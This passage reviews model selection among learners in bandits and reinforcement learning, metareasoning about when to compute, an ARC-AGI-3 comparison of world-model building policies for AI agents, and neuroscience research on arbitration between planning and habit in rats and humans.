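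Their selector, Corral, protects learners that it rarely chooses. Under EXP3, a common alternative, a learner's probability of being chosen falls exponentially as its losses build up, but it falls much more slowly under Corral's basic rule. Suppose one of two learners has an estimated loss 100 higher than the other's, and the selector's learning rate, which controls how strongly it reacts to losses, is 0.1. EXP3 would choose the worse learner 0.005% of the time, while Corral's basic rule would choose it 9% of the time. Corral also sets a small minimum probability for every learner. Roughly each time a learner's probability halves, Corral raises that learner's learning rate, so it can regain its share quickly if it starts to do well.

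With M stable learners, Corral's regret is at most about

√(MT) + M × R_i(T)

where R_i(T) is the regret bound of learner i when it runs alone, and "about" hides constants and logarithms. The difficulty is that the designer must choose the initial learning rate to suit R_i(T), which is usually unknown. One use for Corral is to combine several posterior samplers with different priors, since only one of the priors then has to be right.

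### Holding learners to their claims

*Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that uses each learner's claimed performance but checks it against rewards. Each learner i has a claimed limit R_i(n) on its regret after n turns. The selector gives the next turn to the learner with the lowest claimed regret so far, which keeps the claimed regrets roughly equal.

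A claim also implies a limit on how good the best policy can be. If a learner has averaged 0.5 and claims to have lost at most 0.05 a turn, the best policy can't average much more than 0.55. The selector drops learner i if another learner j has already done better than this limit allows:

average_i + R_i(n_i)/n_i + margin_i < average_j − margin_j

The margins allow for luck and shrink as turns accumulate. Suppose B is correct, one learner always takes the safe action, the other always takes the risky one, and each claims a regret of at most √n. For simplicity, let each margin be 1/√n. After 400 turns each, the safe learner's claim would limit the best average reward to 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.60, but the risky learner's record would put it at 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 or more. This contradiction would typically appear earlier, after about 225 turns each, when the selector would have lost about 45 in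 reward. The Bayes factor needed only about ten trials because A and B make exact predictions about the risky action, while this selector has only the learners' claims and rewards.

A learner that exaggerates its performance doesn't benefit for long under this rule. If learners claim a regret of d√n after n turns, one that halves its d gets four times as many turns, but its claim is easier to disprove. A learner that claims a very high regret is safe from elimination but rarely gets a turn. Honest learners survive, except with a small probability that the designer chooses.

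If B̄ of the M learners make false claims and d* is the value of d for the best honest learner, the selector's regret is at most about

(M × d* + √B̄ × d*²) × √T

With five learners, two false claims and d* = 3, this is about 28√T, compared with 3√T for the best honest learner alone. When the false claims are wrong by a wide margin, the second term is almost constant instead of growing with √T.

Later methods don't rely on the claims. Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, used a selector that starts with a low estimate of each learner's regret and doubles it whenever the rewards are inconsistent with it. They tested it on three neural-network designs learning four Atari games. The selector performed about as well as the best design trained alone, and gave that design between 41% and 58% of the training rounds and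 the rest to worse designs.

They also compared six selectors on simulated movement tasks, using learners with different step sizes. A standard method called UCB was ahead early in training but then stalled, because it kept choosing a learner that had done well early on, even after other step sizes became better. The results are averages of only three runs.

Afshar and colleagues combine selection with posterior sampling. Their selector pools the data from all learners, draws a possible set of average rewards from the posterior, and uses it to estimate each learner's regret so far. The learner with the lowest estimate acts next. The theoretical guarantee assumes a correct prior, but in experiments a selector with a wrong prior could recover if at least one learner had a suitable one.

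### The price of selection

Some of this loss is unavoidable. In *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, Marinov and Zimmert (2021) proved that a selector can't do as well as it would if it knew in advance whether a small set of policies was enough or a larger one was necessary.

The proof uses a safe action that reveals nothing, much like the one in the running example. Two other actions are informative, and there are k policies for choosing between them. In one possible world, none of these policies beats the safe action, and in each of the others, exactly one does. The agent needs about as many informative trials to discover whether a good policy exists as to identify it. If it limits its trials to avoid losses in the first world, it will miss the good policy in some other world.

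Ignoring constants, if a selector guarantees a regret of at most C√T against the safe action, its regret against the larger set must be at least (ln k / C)√T in some world. Suppose ln k is 100. An algorithm designed only for the larger set has a regret of about 10√T. A selector can match this only with C = 10, so its regret could reach 10√T even if the safe action was best all along. With C = 1, its regret against the larger set could reach 100√T. This exact trade-off applies to selectors that choose a policy before seeing the details of the current round, but Marinov and Zimmert also proved that no selector of any kind can meet the original goal.

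An earlier result by Lattimore applies even to a simple choice among K actions. An agent that guarantees a regret of about √T against one favoured action must risk a regret of about K√T against some other. Strongly protecting an incumbent therefore means risking more regret when a rival is better. Selectors can avoid this trade-off if they see the result of every action after each round, as the agent with the display does.

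## Deciding whether to think further

An agent loses reward when it tries out a rival model that does badly. It can often lose less by thinking about the rival instead. A chess player who works out what would follow from a sacrifice uses only time on the clock, even if the sacrifice is unsound. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain in *Selecting Computations* why this changes what an agent should test. An agent that learns by acting should be wary of options that look poor, because it receives the reward of whichever option it tries. Simulating a poor-looking option usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the agent should choose simulations by how much they are likely to improve its decision. It also has to decide when to stop simulating and act.

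Deciding whether to think further is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. The agent must choose between acting on its present beliefs and spending resources on further computation that may overturn them. Those beliefs come from the active model, so the agent is using that model to decide whether to re-examine the model's own recommendation.

### The value of computation

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program could choose what to examine by the expected improvement in its move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea into a general theory. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, give their definition of the value of computation. For a computation c and a belief state b, it is the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing c and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost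 of all that computing:

VOC(c, b) = E[U(b′) | b] − U(b) − E[cost | b]

Here U(b) is the expected value of the action that looks best under b, and b′ is the agent's belief state when it stops computing. The agent performs the computation with the highest value. If no computation has a positive value, it stops and acts.

The agent calculates every expectation in this formula using b, the beliefs that the computation might correct. The final payoff is also an estimate, because when the agent stops, Callaway and colleagues credit it with the reward it expects. They note that this equals the true reward on average if the agent's model is unbiased. If the model is biased, the agent judges its own thinking by a biased standard.

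Suppose an agent's best action is worth 10 for certain. Another action has an estimated value of 8, and the agent's uncertainty about it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The agent can't expect further thought to raise the 8 on average, or it would have raised the estimate already. Thinking helps only if it reveals that the other action is worth more than 10. If a computation revealed the exact value x, the agent would gain x − 10 whenever x was above 10, and nothing otherwise. The average gain is the value of perfect information:

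σ × φ(2/σ) − 2 × [1 − Φ(2/σ)]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the other action is better | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.0085 |
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.000004 |

Before costs, no computation about the other action can be worth more than the figure in the last column.

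Now suppose that finding the exact value lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent uses a standard deviation of 0.5, but it should use 4, because its estimates of this kind typically miss by about 4. Thinking would raise its utility by 0.69 on average, after subtracting the 0.1. The agent calculates that thinking would lower its utility by almost exactly 0.1, so it acts at once. Its arithmetic is correct, but the standard deviation is wrong, and the agent has no reason to check it. This is also why an agent that was certain of model A had no reason to read the display.

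Hay and colleagues proved a related limit on thinking. Under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If each computation costs 0.01, the limit is 79 when the standard deviation is 4 and 0.0004 when the standard deviation is 0.5, so in the second case the agent never starts.

Overconfidence is harder to correct than underconfidence because it keeps the agent from running the computations that would reveal it. An agent that is needlessly unsure will keep thinking and can notice that its estimates hardly change.

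There is some evidence of this in people. In experiments on mathematical problems, *Strategy adoption depends on characteristics of the instruction, learner, and strategy* found that people with less confidence in their existing method were more likely to try a new one they came across. It cites earlier work suggesting that low confidence acts as a "warning signal" to pay attention to information about other strategies. These are correlations, and some confident people may have had good reason to keep their method.

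### Looking one step ahead

To calculate the full value of a computation, an agent would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow it. The usual shortcut is the one-step, or myopic, approximation, which treats each computation as the last. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) explicitly assumes that an agent that plans while acting will never think again after the current step.

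This shortcut can stop the agent too soon. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a familiar option succeeds half the time, while an unfamiliar one succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the unfamiliar option as often as it likes before choosing once. Suppose success is worth 1 and the first simulation fails. The unfamiliar option's expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.44. One more simulation could at best bring it back to 0.5, level with the familiar option, so the one-step calculation gives that simulation no value. But the next two simulations have a 22% chance of both succeeding, which would raise the expected value to 0.56 and change the decision.

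The same thing happens in reverse if the first simulation succeeds. A one-step agent therefore never runs a second simulation, however small the penalty for running one. If the penalty is 0.001 per simulation, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by five, which takes about 14 simulations on average. After penalties, that policy improves on an immediate choice by 0.064, compared with 0.027 for the one-step agent.

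Hay and colleagues also proved that whenever the one-step rule calls for another computation, so does the best policy. The rule therefore errs only by stopping too early, which favours whichever action is currently ahead. It makes this error because changing an agent's mind often takes more than one computation.

Callaway and colleagues reduced the problem with a program that learned from practice how much weight to give a computation's one-step value and the value of perfect information. Before costs are subtracted, the computation's true value normally lies between these two. They tested the program on a task in which an agent could buy up to 29 clues before predicting a yes-or-no outcome. When more than one clue was worth buying, the learned rule did 20.3% better than the one-step rule on average. It was never more than 5.2% below the best possible policy.

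### The regress of judges

Deciding how long to deliberate also takes deliberation. The agent could ask whether that deliberation is worthwhile, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end.

Even the first step can take too much computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, point out that fully comparing strategies' advantages and disadvantages would usually take much longer than simply using the most accurate strategy. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that an agent often does better to perform many ordinary computations than to spend the same effort finding the ideal one. According to Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, the difficulty of finding optimal strategies eventually led a founder of rational metareasoning to abandon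 the approach.

At some point, then, the agent has to decide without deliberating whether to think further. It can follow a fixed rule, such as "think for ten seconds, then act", but it is hard to know where the rule works. *Cognitive success* criticises a published list of conditions for using mental shortcuts. One shortcut is to base a prediction on the cue one recognises best, and the list recommends doing so when the shortcut is right more than half the time. But people don't usually know in advance how often it will be right.

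An agent can also learn a policy for when to think. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network that could choose between ordinary actions and "mental" ones, which returned useful information. Training rewarded good final choices and gave a small penalty for mental actions. After training, the network's internal state determined whether it took another mental action or made a decision, so it needed no separate calculation of whether to think. When it chose between snacks, it considered them in much the same way as people, whose thoughts the researchers inferred from eye movements. It tended to return to the items it had examined least, and with three items it soon stopped examining the worst.

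Evolution can supply a default that needs no learning during the agent's life. People who touch a hot pan pull their hand away without first deciding whether to think about it. Such defaults are fast, but *Cognitive success* notes that any locally adapted method depends on the right environment, so an agent whose environment changes still needs a way to choose among methods.

All these solutions rely on a way of judging that the agent doesn't question at the time. A learned policy or an inherited reflex has at least been shaped by real successes and failures, as the robot's self-estimate was, but a value of computation calculated from untested beliefs has not.

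### Learning which strategy to use

Lieder and Griffiths think that people avoid the regress by learning to predict how well each strategy will work on a particular problem. Their version of the value of computation applies to a whole strategy s:

VOC(s, problem) = E[U | s, problem] − γ × E[T | s, problem]

U is the payoff from the resulting decision, T is the time the strategy takes, and γ is the value of a unit of time, which people can estimate from how much reward they have been earning. The predictions are weighted sums of easily visible features of the problem, so making them takes very little effort. After using a strategy, the person compares its predicted payoff and time with the actual ones and adjusts the weights. In the theory, people also choose strategies by posterior sampling, so they sometimes use ones they have tried less.

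To test the theory, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two methods of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick when the list is short or nearly in order but very slow when it is long and nearly in reverse order. Merge sort takes about the same time whatever the initial order. Each person sorted 11 practice lists of up to 32 numbers, using the method they were told to use. They then saw 18 new lists, some with as many as 64 numbers, and chose a method for each, knowing they would have to carry out one of their choices.

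| Type of list | Better method | Share of choices for merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Long, nearly reversed | Merge sort | 82% |
| Long, nearly in order | Cocktail sort | 30% |
| Short, nearly in order | Cocktail sort | 27% |

The theory predicted that 70.5% of participants would choose merge sort more often on lists where it was better than on lists where it was worse, and 83% did. Theories in which people learn only each method's average performance failed this test, because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists.

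The instructions made everyone practise both methods, so both were compared. People who choose their own methods may not get such balanced evidence. Another experiment came closer to this situation by first encouraging people to think too little. The 144 participants included in the analysis chose between gambles in a virtual casino. At first, high-stakes games were so common that thinking carefully about the low-stakes ones wasted time. Then the high-stakes games disappeared, leaving the low-stakes ones as the only way to win points. Over the remaining blocks, the share of low-stakes games in which people checked any of the possible payoffs rose from 49% to 59%. They had never stopped checking completely, which probably helped them discover that checking had become worthwhile.

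### When should an agent build a model?

The value of computation also applies to building a world model, which takes effort and is worthwhile only if it improves later actions. *Tycho* used the 25 public games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to test who should decide whether to build one. The agent isn't told the rules or goals and has to work them out by playing, and every action counts against its score. A score of 100 means completing all the levels about as efficiently as a human baseline, or better.

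In July 2026, the researchers compared four policies using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Under the first three, the acting model either played without writing a program to represent the game, could write one at any time, or could ask a separate builder to write one. Under the fourth, the automatic check described earlier triggered most calls to the builder.

| Policy | Score | Levels completed (of 183) | Correct predictions of the next screen | Computing cost |
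|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 79.07 | 157 | – | $6,110 |
| Acting model writes it | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | $7,660 |
| Acting model asks a builder | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | $6,510 |
| Automatic repair | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | $9,020 |

The two policies that left the choice to the acting model scored highest, although their programs were much less accurate. Automatic repair corrected errors whether or not they affected the next move, and some of that computation probably did not improve the decision. A program can also predict every movement correctly without identifying the goal.

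The scores don't establish that the acting model is the better judge, because each policy had only one run. Requested building scored 5.43 points higher than automatic repair, but the 95% interval runs from −6.73 to 16.44 and accounts only for the choice of games, not for luck within a run. In one game, the acting model called the builder 13 times and took 314 actions without completing a level. The program reproduced the game's movements, but neither the acting model nor the builder worked out the objective. Under automatic repair, the agent completed all eight levels of the same game.

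The researchers repeated the comparison in November with four newer models and three runs for each policy. Every policy now averaged at least 98.68, so they compared the number of actions and the cost instead. These are averages per run:

| Model | No program | Acting model writes it | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 actions, $26 | 6,623 actions, $35 | 6,516 actions, $164 |
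| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 actions, $49 | 6,763 actions, $62 | 6,277 actions, $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 actions, $142 | 8,092 actions, $146 | 7,050 actions, $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 actions, $164 | 7,234 actions, $158 | 6,791 actions, $449 |

OpenAI's two GPT models built programs without prompting. The two Claude models called the builder only once in the twelve runs that left the choice to them, though they wrote some search code of their own. Automatic repair reduced the number of actions they took by 6–14%, at about three times the cost.

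Whether the Claude models built too little depends on how much an action is worth. Compared with playing without a program, automatic repair cost about 25 cents per action saved for Fable 5.2 and about 55 cents for Opus 5.5. The benchmark counts actions but not computation, so by its standard both models should have built more, though someone paying for the computation might disagree. When GPT-6.2 Sol decided for itself when to build, each action saved cost about 2 cents. Automatic repair saved it roughly another 100 actions, at more than a dollar each, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

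## Arbitration between planning and habit

People and other animals also have to decide when planning is worth the effort and when a stored value is good enough. Neuroscientists call this arbitration. The main theories differ on which part of the system makes the decision. In one, the decision comes from comparing the uncertainty of planning and habit. In another, it depends on the habit system's estimates alone, and in a third, a separate arbitrator tracks how well each system performs.

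### Devaluation experiments

Much of the evidence comes from rats. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers a food pellet to a compartment called the magazine, and then to enter the magazine to eat. The researchers then devalue the food, either by feeding the rat pellets until it is full or by pairing the pellets with illness. Finally, they let the rat press the lever again but deliver no food, so that it can't learn anything new about the result of pressing.

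If the rat plans, it should press less, because pressing leads to food it no longer wants. If it relies on a stored value for pressing, it should keep pressing as much as before, because that value doesn't record which food it came from.

Moderately trained rats press much less after devaluation. Extensively trained rats press about as often as rats whose food is still good, which suggests that habit has taken over. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes two exceptions. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods still respond to devaluation after extensive training. Rats also become less willing after devaluation to enter the magazine, the last action before the food, however long they have trained. The evidence for the second exception is weaker, because in the main experiment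 the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled healthy rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

Brain damage can change these results. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but still respond to devaluation after extensive training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, ignore devaluation even after moderate training. So each system can control behavior when the other is missing. Lesions of another prefrontal area, the infralimbic cortex, can bring planning back in rats that have already formed a habit. Those rats evidently could still plan while habit controlled their behavior.

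### Comparing the two systems' uncertainty

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed the theory mentioned earlier, in which control goes to the system whose estimate is less uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the estimate's variance, which reflects how far off the estimate is likely to be. Randomness in the rewards doesn't count as uncertainty. If an action is rewarded half the time and a system has estimated that rate precisely, the variance of its estimate is close to zero.

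Planning makes better use of limited experience than habit does. A rat that has learned what each action leads to can use new information about the food to revise the value of every earlier step at once. The habit system learns the value of pressing the lever from its stored value for the next step, so new information about the food changes the value of pressing the lever only after further trials. Planning's estimates are therefore more certain early in training.

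With practice, the stored values become more accurate. Planning has to take shortcuts because an animal can't consider every possible consequence, and these add a further error that practice doesn't remove. The theory represents this error as noise added at each step of the search. Looking up a stored value takes no search, so the habitual estimate of the lever's value eventually becomes more certain than the planned one. Evaluating the magazine takes one step fewer, so the planned estimate can remain more certain there.

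Neither system ever becomes completely certain, because both give less weight to old experience in case the task changes. This explains the result with two actions and two foods. The rat divides its experience between the actions, and more training can't make up the shortfall because old trials count for less. The lack of data affects habit more than planning, so planning keeps control.

The following example uses invented figures. Let n be the number of trials with an action that still count, where the total across all actions is at most 50. Suppose the habit system's variance is 0.6/n, and the planning system's is 0.2/n plus 0.005 for each step of search. The lever requires two steps and the magazine requires one.

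| Situation | n | Planning's variance | Habit's variance | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, moderate training | 10 | 0.030 | 0.060 | Planning |
| Lever, extensive training | 50 | 0.014 | 0.012 | Habit |
| Two actions for two foods, extensive training | 25 each | 0.018 | 0.024 | Planning |
| Magazine, extensive training | 50 | 0.009 | 0.012 | Planning |

Simulations of the full theory gave the same pattern. However, the switch to habit depends on an assumed search noise, which no one had measured in rats.

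The theory also offers a new explanation for why devaluation affects some actions only if the animal has already tasted the food in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the animal needs this experience to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggest that the tasting instead makes planning more certain, so that planning rather than habit controls the action. If they are right, devaluation should affect these actions even without the tasting in animals with a damaged habit system.

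Under this design, the evidence about the planning and habit systems comes from the systems themselves, and the variance of each system's estimates depends on its own assumptions. Pairing the food with illness makes the habit system's stored value for the lever badly wrong but doesn't raise its variance, so the theory predicts that a well-trained rat will keep pressing. Real rats do keep pressing, and the theory needs this flaw to reproduce their behavior.

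### Deciding whether planning is worth the wait

If both systems calculate a value before every choice, relying on habit saves no time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) raised this objection in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* and cited the behaviour of rats in mazes. At a fork, a rat often pauses and turns its head towards one arm and then the other before choosing. It does this less as it gains experience, which suggests that it has stopped planning.

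In their theory, an animal plans about an action a only if

VPI(a) > R̄ × τ

Here τ is the time that planning takes and R̄ is the average reward the animal has been earning per unit of time, so the right-hand side is the reward it gives up by waiting. VPI is the value of perfect information, as in the previous section. The calculation uses only the habit system's range of likely values for each action, so the active model's own estimates determine whether the planning system is used.

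Suppose the rat forgoes 0.05 units of reward by taking time to plan. Early in training, the habit system's estimate for the lever might be 0.1 higher than for the alternative, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Knowing the lever's exact value would be worth about 0.076, so the rat plans. After long training, the gap might be 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.2. The information would then be worth only about 0.000001, so the rat presses without planning. If two levers led to equally good foods, the gap would be zero. With the standard deviation still 0.2, the information would be worth about 0.08, so the rat would plan however long it had trained.

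The simulated rats were still planning after 40 training trials but relied on habit after 240. When the food was devalued after 240 trials, they kept pressing at first. No food arrived during the test, so the average reward fell, and the rats gave up less reward by waiting. The stored values of the two actions also drew closer together, which made information more valuable. Eventually the rats began to plan again and changed their behaviour.

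The two theories make different predictions about extensively trained animals that can choose freely between two actions:

| Available actions | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions, different foods of equal value | Planning | Planning |
| Two actions, different foods of clearly different value | Planning | Habit |
| Two actions, same food | Either | Planning |

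The existing experiments covered only the first two rows, where the theories agree. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment on the other two.

Reaction times give their theory some separate support. In one experiment, people had to learn whether to touch a screen when they saw a particular symbol, and the rule later reversed without warning. They took longer to start responding while working out the rule than when applying it, but the movement itself took the same time throughout. This fits the idea that they stopped planning once they knew the rule. The theory is less accurate about how reaction time grows with the number of options. It predicts a linear increase, but in unpractised people the increase is logarithmic.

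The rule's weakness is that it assumes planning would give a perfect answer. At the start of a task, neither system has useful information, so an animal that follows the rule wastes time planning. The opposite problem arises when only the planning system receives new information. Keramati and colleagues give verbal instructions as an example. An instruction can make planning much more accurate, but it leaves the stored values unchanged, so it doesn't affect the decision whether to plan.

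Suppose a colleague tells a commuter that a new bridge has halved the journey by the right-hand road. The commuter's habit system assigns a low value to turning right, with little uncertainty, so the value of information is almost zero and the commuter turns left without thinking. Devaluing a reward eventually reduces an animal's earnings, which lowers the cost of waiting, but here the left-hand road is as good as ever, so nothing lowers that cost. Under the rule, the commuter could keep missing the bridge until an occasional random choice of the right-hand road revealed it.

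### A separate arbitrator

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, used a separate arbitrator to judge the model-based and model-free systems. It relies on the errors in their past predictions rather than on what the systems imply about their own accuracy.

For habit, the relevant error is the difference between the reward a person expected and the reward that came. The arbitrator keeps a running average Ω of the size of these errors, which it updates after each trial:

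Ω_new = Ω + η × (|error| − Ω)

where η sets how quickly old errors fade. Habit's reliability is 1 − Ω/(largest error so far). If the largest error is 1, Ω is 0.5 and η is 0.2, an error of only 0.1 lowers Ω to 0.42 and raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.58.

For planning, the relevant errors are about what an action leads to, such as expecting one room and arriving in another. As Ding (2025), in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, sets out the calculation, it simplifies to

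(1 + number of accurate predictions) / (2 + number of predictions)

so eight accurate predictions out of ten give a reliability of 0.75.

Control shifts gradually between planning and habit. The weight on planning, P, changes at the rate α(1 − P) − βP. The rate of movement towards planning, α, falls as habit becomes more reliable, and the rate of movement towards habit, β, falls as planning becomes more reliable. If both rates stay constant, P settles at α/(α + β), so α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 would give planning a weight of 0.75. Other things being equal, habit gets more weight because planning takes more effort.

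Lee and colleagues tested the model with a computer game that people played in a brain scanner. Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* describes how players chose left or right twice to move through a series of rooms, then collected the coins in the last one. In some rounds only one colour of coin was worth money, and the colour could change, while in others every coin counted. The researchers also varied how predictable the moves were, so that a choice sometimes led to its usual room 90% of the time and sometimes only 50%.

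A change of colour makes stored values unreliable, because a room that gave a large reward in the last round may now be worthless. Unpredictable moves make planning unreliable. As the model predicts, people planned more when only one colour counted and when the moves were predictable.

In the scans, activity in two areas at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, was related to both reliabilities and to the comparison between them. The more control planning had, the weaker the connection was between these areas and the posterior putamen, which is involved in habit. The researchers found no similar effect on the areas involved in planning. They suggest the arbitrator works mainly by restraining habit. O'Doherty has speculated that habit may be the default, though he presented this as something to test.

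Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, replicated and extended the study with 24 people, 22 of them in the scanner. They again varied how predictable the moves were, and also gave people either two or four options at the second choice. They expected the extra options to overload planning and push people towards habit. In their analysis, people planned more when they had more options, unless the moves were also unpredictable, in which case they relied more on habit.

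This conclusion comes from the best of 117 versions of the arbitration model. That version fitted people's choices better than the 2014 one did. The scans again showed activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex related to the reliability of each system. This activity was most closely related to the reliability of whichever system was more reliable at the time. The replication is useful but not independent, because Lee and O'Doherty worked on both studies.

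Ding, a student of O'Doherty's, tested the same idea in 452 people online and then in a second sample. Errors in predicting rewards and errors in predicting what an action leads to both affected how much people planned, as did errors in the rewards that planning itself had predicted.

A difficulty with these experiments is that the reliability and usefulness of planning tend to change together. When a choice leads to its usual room only half the time, planning is both less reliable and less useful. A person who weighed the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes might therefore behave much like one who tracked prediction errors.

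### Costs and benefits

Researchers often use the two-step task to separate planning from habit in people. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task. A person first chooses between two pictures. Each picture leads to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other picture's screen 30% of the time. On the second screen, the person chooses again and may win a reward.

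Suppose someone chooses the first picture, lands on the less likely screen and wins. Model-free control favours the same picture next time, because a reward followed it. Model-based control favours the other picture, because it is more likely to lead to the screen where they won. People's choices usually show both patterns.

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) showed that planning earns hardly more than habit in the original task, which is a drawback for studying arbitration. It also introduced a version in which planning has a larger advantage. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, then told people before each trial whether the reward would be normal or several times larger. People planned more for the larger rewards in the new version, but not in the original.

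Past prediction errors alone can't easily explain this result, because raising the stakes on a single trial makes a better choice worth more without changing how well either system has been predicting. The result fits Keramati and colleagues' view that animals weigh the benefit of planning against the resources it uses. It doesn't support their assumption that the estimate of this benefit comes entirely from the habit system, because people seem to have learned how much planning helps in each version of the task.

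Ding also looked for cost-benefit arbitration and found no support for it. But this was an extra analysis of an experiment designed to vary reliability, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the stakes directly would provide.

### Interfering with the brain and recording from it

Brain scans can show that activity changes with reliability, but not that this activity determines whether planning or habit controls behavior. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) used magnetic pulses to temporarily disrupt part of the brain. Each of 25 people did the two-step task on three days, once after pulses to the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, once after pulses to the right, and once after pulses to the top of the head as a control.

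Pulses on the right side of the head reduced model-based control compared with pulses on the top (p = 0.01), but didn't significantly change model-free control. The difference between right and left wasn't significant (p = 0.13), so the experiment doesn't establish that the effect is specific to the right side. After pulses on the left, people with better working memory kept more of their model-based control.

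Smittenaar and colleagues suggest that the pulses made planning less certain and so reduced its influence, as the theory of Daw, Niv and Dayan predicts. But the pulses may have made people worse at planning without affecting arbitration. The pulses targeted a brain area that probably helps with planning, not the one that Lee and colleagues identified with the arbitrator.

Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, recorded 661 individual neurons while two macaques did a version of the two-step task. Many neurons in all four regions they studied carried information about the value of the first choice:

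| Region | Neurons recorded | Model-based value only | Both kinds of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 240 | 30% | 18% |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 187 | 19% | 4% |
| Caudate | 115 | 23% | 8% |
| Putamen | 119 | 24% | 5% |

They conclude that the anterior cingulate cortex, which had by far the most neurons carrying both kinds of value, may play a part in arbitration. But an arbitrator like Lee and colleagues' would need each system's reliability as well as its values. The recordings also didn't include the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, so they can't show which of the two areas matters more.

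The monkeys' choices were mainly model-based despite extensive training. The reward for each option could change every five to nine trials, which may explain the apparent conflict with the rat experiments. Daw, Niv and Dayan had predicted that frequent changes would favour planning, because they leave the habit system with too little relevant experience.

A brain might not need a separate arbitrator. Wang and Averbeck (2024), in *Network computational mechanism underlying uncertainty-driven arbitration*, trained a single artificial neural network with 128 units on a two-step task in which it sometimes received wrong information about where its choice had led. When this information was accurate, the network's activity settled into one of two patterns, depending on which action usually led where, and its choices were model-based. When the information was poor, the activity stayed between the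 two patterns and the choices were model-free. The network's ordinary activity produced this switch without a component that compared two systems. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but not that brains use it.

### Are there really two systems?

All of these theories assume that planning and habit are distinct enough to compete. Feher da Silva and Hare challenged the human evidence for this in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). They gave people fuller instructions for the two-step task, including a story that explained why a choice sometimes led to the less likely place. People's choices then looked almost entirely model-based. Simulations showed that someone who only plans, but misunderstands the task, can produce the usual mixture of results.

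If this criticism is right, an apparent shift from planning to habit in a two-step experiment may be a shift from one model of the task to another, or a change in how well people understand the task.

In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, Collins and Cockburn (2020) make the broader criticism that researchers have too readily treated "model-based" and "model-free" as two systems in the brain, when the terms describe types of algorithm. Learning also depends on other processes, such as working memory, which can make choices look more model-based or more model-free.

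Several of the studies above provide evidence for this view. Daw, Gershman and colleagues expected activity in the ventral striatum to reflect only model-free predictions, but it reflected model-based predictions too. In the best version of Kim and colleagues' model, the habit system stored a separate set of values for each colour of coin. Such a habit can adjust at once when the valuable colour changes, so it looks a little like planning. Miranda and colleagues also warn that a sophisticated model-free strategy could have produced some of the signals they took to be model-based.

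Ding replies to doubts about the model-free system with brain scans of many people doing the two-step task. The scans showed both model-free and model-based learning signals in the striatum, and model-free calculations appeared to be widespread among people who used different strategies. This makes it less likely that the model-free pattern is only a product of confusing instructions. It doesn't fully answer Feher da Silva and Hare, because someone planning with a mistaken model might produce brain signals that also resemble model-free learning.

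The rat experiments are a better reply because they don't depend on verbal instructions, and because damage to different parts of the brain removes either the response to devaluation or the habit that replaces it. That is good evidence for at least two separable ways of controlling an action, but not that there are only two, or that habit works exactly as the model-free algorithms do. A choice between planning and habit also leaves out the different strategies that people can learn.

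### Which design fits best?

The effect of training doesn't distinguish between the three designs, because simulations of all three reproduce it. The human experiments are evidence against a design in which the habit system alone determines when to plan. People plan less when the consequences of their actions become unpredictable, but Keramati and colleagues' rule doesn't depend on how well planning is working. Unpredictable consequences should, if anything, make the habit system's value estimates more uncertain, which under the rule would lead to more planning.

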